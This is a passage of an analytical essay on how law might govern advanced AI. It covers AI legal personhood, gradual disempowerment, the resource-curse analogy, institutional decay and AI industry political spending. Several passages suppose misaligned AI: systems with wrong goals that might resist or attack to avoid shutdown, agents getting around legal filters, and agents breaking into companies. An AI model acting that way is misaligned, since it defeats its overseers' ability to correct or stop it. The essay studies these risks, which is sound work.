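Company law suggests a more practical approach. A company exists as an entry in a register, without a body or mind, and has its own assets and people authorised to act for it. Kolt and colleagues recommend registering AI models and identifying individual systems, mainly to make them easier to monitor. A registered AI person could similarly consist of a named account, a minimum sum of money and a list of the copies allowed to sign for it. The lender in the example would then have a claim on the account, whichever copy took out the loan. Registration would also let a government limit how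 many such persons exist. That limit would be essential if they ever got the vote, because a system that could copy itself freely could create a majority.

### Whether obedience presupposes alignment

A sceptic could say that legal alignment assumes what it is supposed to achieve. If developers could make an AI system reliably obey the law, they could presumably make it reliably do other things too, and would have largely solved the alignment problem. Kolt similarly observes that getting agents to follow their users' instructions is already difficult, and that getting them to regard the law as binding is harder still.

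Kolt and colleagues don't claim that law replaces technical work on alignment. Alignment also involves deciding what an AI system should do, and law offers a detailed answer that doesn't come from a company. They regard obedience to law as a minimum, since plenty of cruel or dangerous behaviour is legal. Some of their measures don't depend on the agent's motives. A filter can block a payment that would break the law, and a hospital can deny an agent access to patient records until the agent has the approval a human would need. These measures are useful now, though a sufficiently capable agent might find ways around them.

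Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for AI systems with the wrong goals, but it assumes that these systems pursue their goals rationally and care about the long run. They also see rights as a precondition for imposing duties, since an AI system that owns nothing can't pay a fine. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI systems to have duties whether or not they have rights. The two views are compatible if they apply to different systems, since only agents that aren't built to respect the law need the threat of losing something to make them do their duty.

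For the AI agents of 2026, building in obedience is more useful than granting rights. These agents can break into companies, but their developers can still switch them off, so people have little to gain from bargaining with them. The case for rights applies to systems that people can no longer reliably control, and a legislature would have trouble deciding when to grant them. Acting early would give property to systems that didn't yet threaten anyone, but a system able to resist might attack before it received rights, because it would have every reason to expect its owner to shut it down.

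## How AI could weaken the institutions that govern it

Nearly every measure considered so far, from taxes on computing to property rights for AI systems, relies on legislatures and courts to act broadly in people's interest. Powerful AI might make them less willing or less able to do so, in which case law would work well now but fail when people need it most.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could weaken the institutions that govern it. In this account, people lose influence over markets, governments and culture because AI takes over the work they used to do there, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or machines that conspire against people.

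### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems mostly give people what they want, though very imperfectly, and argue that nothing guarantees this. People steer them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also have to meet people's needs to some extent because they can't run without people. A dictator who never faces an election still needs soldiers who obey and farmers healthy enough to bring in the harvest. This dependence may well give people more influence than their deliberate acts do, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

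| | What it needs from people today | What AI could supply instead | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Labour, and customers with wages to spend | Labour, and automated firms that buy from each other | Influence over what firms produce |
| Governments | Taxes, soldiers, police, officials | Taxable AI profits, automated surveillance and weapons, software that applies the rules | The power to refuse orders, withhold taxes or revolt |
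| Culture | Authors, audiences, believers | Content that AI systems write, read and pass on | The limit that an idea can't destroy all its followers and survive |

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Growers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because they earn a living from it, and their customers can buy it mainly because they are paid for their own work. If AI did most work, most workers would lose their income unless governments redistributed money to them.

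People could get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people account for 90 of the 100 spent in an economy each year. AI then makes the economy grow to 1,000, and people's spending doubles to 180. They live much better, but their share of spending has dropped from 90% to 18%, and firms mostly serve other customers, such as automated companies building data centres. If those customers bid up the price of land and energy until the things people need cost three times as much, people end up a third poorer than they were at the start.

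One could object that people own the automated companies, so the other 82% is still ultimately human spending. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners who insist on approving decisions would lose business to owners who don't, and that markets may become too fast for anyone to follow. That is plausible for trading and logistics. It is less obvious that shareholders would lose control over how much profit a company pays them, since that takes only an occasional vote.

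They also expect people to stop training for jobs that they think AI will take, which would make AI more likely to take those jobs. Such forecasts don't always discourage training, however. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, according to Works in Progress.

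Governments depend on people for force as well as money. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting, but their commanders held them back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated police and weapons would hold back only if someone had designed them to. Good enough surveillance could also make such a march less likely, because the government could find the organisers first.

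Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating beliefs and customs as things that spread from person to person, some by helping their hosts and others by exploiting them. Until now, even a harmful belief has needed living believers. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. A belief that AI systems repeated to each other could persist without any people holding it.

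Something slightly like this has already happened. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Journalists and users published the conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small. The case shows that machines can copy a pattern easily, but it is not an example of culture without people, since Sydney spread largely because people found it entertaining.

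### How one failure could cause another

One system can weaken another that people usually expect to correct it. Voters who dislike what markets do can elect a government to regulate them, but companies can also use their profits to influence voters and the government. Tobacco companies did this for decades, targeting both legislators and public attitudes to smoking. A company that gains from replacing workers with AI could likewise pay for campaigns to make the replacement legal and socially acceptable, then use the extra profit to fund more campaigns.

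A remedy for one problem can also create another. Suppose AI puts half the population out of work and the government supports them with a tax on AI companies. This repairs the economic damage, but it leaves these people dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government cancels an election, they can't pressure it by striking, and it can cut off their payments. Asking the same government to protect them from manipulative AI content would also give it control over what they read.

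All of this depends on AI becoming cheaper than people at most work, including police work. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't quantify it. They support this mostly by describing mechanisms, each with a historical parallel. Their argument about governments seems the strongest, because it rests on long experience of what rulers do when they don't need their subjects.

### The intelligence curse

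In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil, which lets some governments fund themselves without taxing many people. Such governments, which political scientists call rentier states, often neglect ordinary citizens. In the original essay, Drago argues that AI resembles oil because only very rich organisations can develop the most powerful AI, a few companies and states will control it, and whoever earns money from it won't need people for revenue. Drago also compares AI displacing human work to coal displacing wood as a fuel.

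AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to invest in its people. Suppose a country spends $1 billion on schools, which eventually raises its workers' output by $5 billion. If the government collects 30% of that in tax, it gets back $1.5 billion, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue would build the schools. If AI cuts the value of the extra skills by 80%, the schools add only $1 billion to output and bring in $300 million in tax. That ruler then has no reason to build them, though one who needs parents' votes still does.

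Drago and Laine expect companies to gradually stop needing people. Unlike a laptop, which needed an analyst to use it, an AI system might do a junior analyst's whole job for $10,000 a year. Most firms would first hire fewer juniors and later dismiss existing staff, perhaps during a recession, with senior staff going last. The Stanford researchers found that young people's employment fell in jobs exposed to AI. This is consistent with the start of that process, but also with a much milder outcome in which firms go no further.

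*The Intelligence Curse* argues that the curse is avoidable. It proposes protecting society against AI disasters, so that fear of them doesn't become a reason to centralise power, and bringing institutions closer to the people they serve. But it argues that institutional reform wouldn't be stable by itself, because the incentives that make reform necessary would continue to undermine it. It therefore opposes relying mainly on law and also calls for technology that keeps people economically useful.

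### What oil did to different countries

The comparison with oil is useful because many countries have found oil or minerals, with very different results. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but stresses that some, such as Norway and Botswana, did well while others, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, did badly.

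In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) attribute the difference mainly to the quality of institutions. A resource discovery adds to national income where the law protects producers. But if courts are weak and officials are corrupt, ambitious people can earn more by fighting over resource income than by running a business, so the discovery draws talent away from production.

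Their companion paper, *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), estimates this effect using data from 87 countries, with institutional quality measured from 0 to 1. In its main estimate, an increase in primary exports worth 10% of national income changes yearly growth by −1.43 percentage points plus 1.54 times institutional quality. Growth falls by about 0.7 points a year at a quality of 0.5 and rises by about 0.1 at a quality of 1. The loss disappears only at about 0.93, a level that 15 of the 87 countries reached. If AI followed the same pattern, a country somewhat better governed than average would suffer less damage but would not avoid it.

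Growth is also the wrong outcome to use when testing a theory about power. Kuwait's government gets around 90% of its revenue from oil and gives its citizens free health care and many public jobs. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis are still far richer than most people. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may therefore treat them generously but leave them few ways to object if it stops.

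Political scientists disagree about whether oil undermines democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that it does. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the income that foreign oil companies had previously kept. If they are right, who receives the money matters more than how much oil there is. That would be a problem for proposals to give governments large stakes in AI companies, because if the stakes paid off, those governments would become more like rentier states.

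The histories of Norway and Botswana support setting the rules before money from natural resources arrives. Norway had an advantage because its governments had answered to parliament since 1884, and it already had honest officials and strong unions when drillers found the Ekofisk oil field in 1969. In Botswana, which became independent in 1966, the government placed mineral rights under national control before large-scale diamond mining began, so no single tribe could claim the proceeds.

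But an early start isn't enough. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 and remained one through decades when most of South America was under military rule, yet its institutions later collapsed. Mehlum and colleagues discuss the possibility of a "double resource curse", in which resource income also makes bad institutions worse. *It's the rents, stupid! The political economy of the resource curse* treats institutions as an equilibrium that lasts only while the people with power have reason to keep it. If that is right, a country can't rely on building good institutions in advance, because AI may change who has power.

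Norway also never tested the extreme case, in which a well-governed democracy hardly depends on its people at all, and no other country has tested it yet. Even in very good years for oil, the Norwegian government gets most of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to work, fight and staff its ministries. Norway's example shows that a well-governed democracy can stay well governed when it depends somewhat less on its people.

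### States that are too strong or too weak

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that advanced AI could also make states either too strong or too weak for freedom. They build on Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to control the state.

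A trial that French tax officials reported on in 2022 is a mild example of the first danger. Software searched aerial photographs of nine departments for undeclared swimming pools and found over 20,000, worth about €10 million in tax. Many people will be glad that the owners paid, but a government could use similar software to find out who attended a protest. The same increase in capacity can therefore improve tax collection and weaken one of the checks on the government.

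Bullock, Hammond and Krier emphasize the discretion of ordinary officials. A clerk who decides benefit claims may bend a rule for a widow who missed a deadline. Software applies rules more consistently and doesn't take bribes, but it moves the clerk's discretion to whoever writes and configures the system. A few people could then change how an entire agency behaves without persuading thousands of clerks.

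A company that supplies an AI system to a government may become a new check on that government. In February 2026 the American defence department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so the Trump administration told agencies to stop using its models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked those measures in March. This kind of check is fragile because the government can look for another supplier.

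The state becomes too weak if private groups use AI to overwhelm or bypass it. When the Federal Communications Commission considered repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2017, it received more than 22 million public comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Many of the fakes repeated the same text under different names. A language model could word each one differently, and an agency that couldn't tell which comments came from real citizens might start ignoring all of them.

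The two dangers can exist in the same country, since a government can watch its citizens closely and still be unable to control its largest companies. They also make remedies harder to choose, because giving the state more power to restrain companies increases the first danger, while spreading powerful AI widely increases the second.

### Institutions that decay from within

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) describe a different mechanism in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They think that universities, courts, newspapers and government agencies work because of the relationships and habits of the people inside them, and that AI damages those relationships and habits even when it works as intended. This mechanism doesn't require AI to be better than people or to put anyone out of work.

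One charge is that AI undermines expertise. Suppose junior officials in a tax office learn the law by handling simple returns under experienced colleagues. If software takes over the simple returns, the office saves money immediately and nothing seems wrong. But when the experienced officials retire, their successors won't have learned enough to notice the software's mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that using AI can erode skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When their doctors later worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall. It also doesn't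 show that patients did worse overall, because the doctors normally had the AI's help.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI removes the moments in decision-making when people would have stopped to disagree. Their main American example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up in 2025 to cut spending. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool processed only part of each contract and valued more than a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked over 2,000 for possible cancellation. Officials said that staff reviewed the results, but such a review can easily become a formality when reviewers have 2,000 contracts to check and little time.

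Their last charge is that AI isolates people. A student who asks a chatbot instead of a classmate gets an answer without having to put up with anyone, and so gets less practice at belonging to an institution. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thinks this is probably the hardest charge to dispute. But he points out that respect for institutional roles was declining well before these systems existed, and compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire.

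Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey mostly compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, though they admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". For people who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to a mediocre chatbot may be no help at all. Perlman recommends weighing the drawbacks and benefits of each use of AI separately. He discloses that Claude helped him draft the reply.

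That seems the better approach for most uses, though the harms Hartzog and Silbey describe are easy to leave out because they appear late and no one budgets for them. A court could count the hours AI saves its clerks this year, but it would struggle to measure how many good judges it will lack in 2045. Their claim that AI is "a death sentence" for civic institutions goes well beyond the evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with their own closing warning, which applies if no rules limit AI's spread and so leaves open the possibility that rules could work.

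### Large models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) offer a less bleak comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses a huge number of facts about supply and demand into one figure and loses most of the detail. A language model does something similar with text, so a person who asks it for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

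This view suggests more specific worries than the end of human culture. One is that models may make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were more alike. Farrell and colleagues think that developers could counter this loss of variety by building models with different perspectives that debate one another.

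They also see a conflict over money between those who produce information and those who distribute it. Each needs the other, but profits by paying the other less. A few companies own the largest models, which can process nearly all available text at once, so the distributors are in an unusually strong position. If newspapers can't earn enough to employ reporters, the models will also have less new information to draw on.

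Models can also influence opinion directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 British adults. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. The same ability can therefore spread errors or correct them, and much depends on who instructs the model.

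Societies have brought earlier technologies of this kind under control by building new institutions, including editors and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues emphasise that this took long and deliberate effort. Their comparison gives reason for hope, but it depends on large models not being agents, and they wrote in March 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Printing presses never acted on their own, so the history of print is a good guide to AI that supplies text but a much poorer guide to AI that carries out tasks.

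### Political money and government contracts

American elections are an obvious place to look for signs that AI companies are already taking over politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta funded its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

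The strategy follows that of the cryptocurrency industry, whose Fairshake committees and their affiliates spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised the industry. Brown lost, though he might have lost anyway in a state that Trump won easily. Such spending can work even if it doesn't change an election result, because other legislators may drop a bill rather than risk becoming the next target. This effect is very hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

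AI companies have not got everything they wanted from their political spending. Congress has not blocked state AI laws, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, though in a weaker form than its legislature had passed. The industry is also divided, which gives legislators more freedom. But much of the money supporting stricter rules also came from an AI company. If both sides of the debate depend on AI profits, proposals that would hurt every developer may find few rich supporters.

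Governments are coming to rely on these companies. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. Low prices save taxpayers money at first, but an agency that has reorganised its work around one company's model may struggle to switch when the price rises, or to investigate the company impartially.

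These are early signs of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they fall far short of disempowerment. Rich industries lobbied legislatures long before AI, and the federal government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on individuals' income and wages. A sharp fall in that share while spending on AI-run policing rose would be a better warning sign.

### Whether people would resist

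Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual decline leave out much of how people would respond. In these accounts, feedback nearly always makes matters worse, as if nobody would notice and push back. Industrialisation provoked machine-breaking, unions and revolutionary parties, and opponents of AI have already held hunger strikes and labour strikes and tried to corrupt training data. He notes that the workers under threat this time include many skilled professionals, who may be good at organising.

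He also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone. The European Union regulates markets more strictly and has stronger social protection than the United States, while China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Countries could therefore fare differently, and those that fared well could serve as an example to the rest. But they would have to withstand competition from countries that adopted AI with fewer limits.

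Jedlička doesn't assume that resistance would succeed, or even that everyone would resist. People whose jobs and savings depended on AI companies might form a bloc to defend those companies. His objection is a reason to doubt that people would lose power peacefully, but a violent conflict over AI isn't reassuring either. A general strike can stop a country today, but it would achieve little once machines did the work, so resistance is most likely to succeed while many people still see no need for it.

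### Votes and property

A simpler reply is that people's power doesn't rest only on their work. Pensioners do little paid work and pay little tax on wages, yet most rich democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. This is good evidence that people can be politically strong without being economically necessary, but weaker evidence about a society in which nobody is economically necessary. Pensioners live among younger people who love them, who expect to grow old themselves, and who staff the offices that pay their pensions.

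Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. The vote gave the poor lasting influence, whereas elites could have withdrawn a promise of generous treatment once the unrest ended. If this is right, automating policing threatens democracy more than automating offices does, because it removes the fear that made elites concede. But once people have the vote, taking it away requires officials who will carry out the order, which is still a reason to keep humans in those jobs.

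Property also gives people an income without work. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would entrench existing powers and reduce society's incentive to care about people. Someone born without property could no longer rise through talent, so the distribution of wealth when AI arrived might last for a very long time.

Even existing owners might not keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This precedent is only partly discouraging, because many aristocrats remained rich for generations, and for most people, losing relative influence but living comfortably would be much better than poverty.

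### Stronger institutions and earlier rules

AI could also make institutions work better. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had small groups of British people discuss divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group, using its members' opinions and criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, but a model can serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators cannot do.

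Regulators could use AI to read companies' safety reports, and citizens could use it to understand a bill or write to their representative. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey discuss, think AI could make bureaucracies more transparent if a named person remains accountable for each decision and can check that the system works. But lobbyists get the same tools and usually adopt them faster than public agencies do. Better technology helps the public only if agencies have the money and staff to use it.

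Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of property. They expect these to be stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether. But a stopgap that lasted twenty years could be very valuable if governments used the time well.

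Rules that a government adopts while it still needs its citizens may last after it stops needing them, particularly if the rules are hard to repeal. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund, and politicians have not been able to spend it. But ordinary law sets the yearly dividend, and when the governor cut it in 2016, the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A dividend from AI profits would therefore be safer if the constitution protected the payment itself.

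The development economist Todd Moss proposed in *Oil to Cash* (2011) that governments pay oil income directly to citizens and then tax some of it back. The government would then have to ask citizens for money again, and they would have a reason to watch how it was spent. The same approach could work for profits from AI, although a government that controlled an automated police force could take the money without citizens' consent.

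The most urgent rules may be those about force, such as a requirement that people make up most of the police and the army and keep a legal right to refuse unlawful orders. Governments would give up little by adopting this requirement today, because machines can't yet do most of these jobs. They would give up more as machines improve, and those that expect their rivals to automate will be reluctant to commit to it. Limits on company money in politics are hard to impose in the United States because the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* protects independent political spending by corporations. Congress could still require fuller disclosure of who pays for it.
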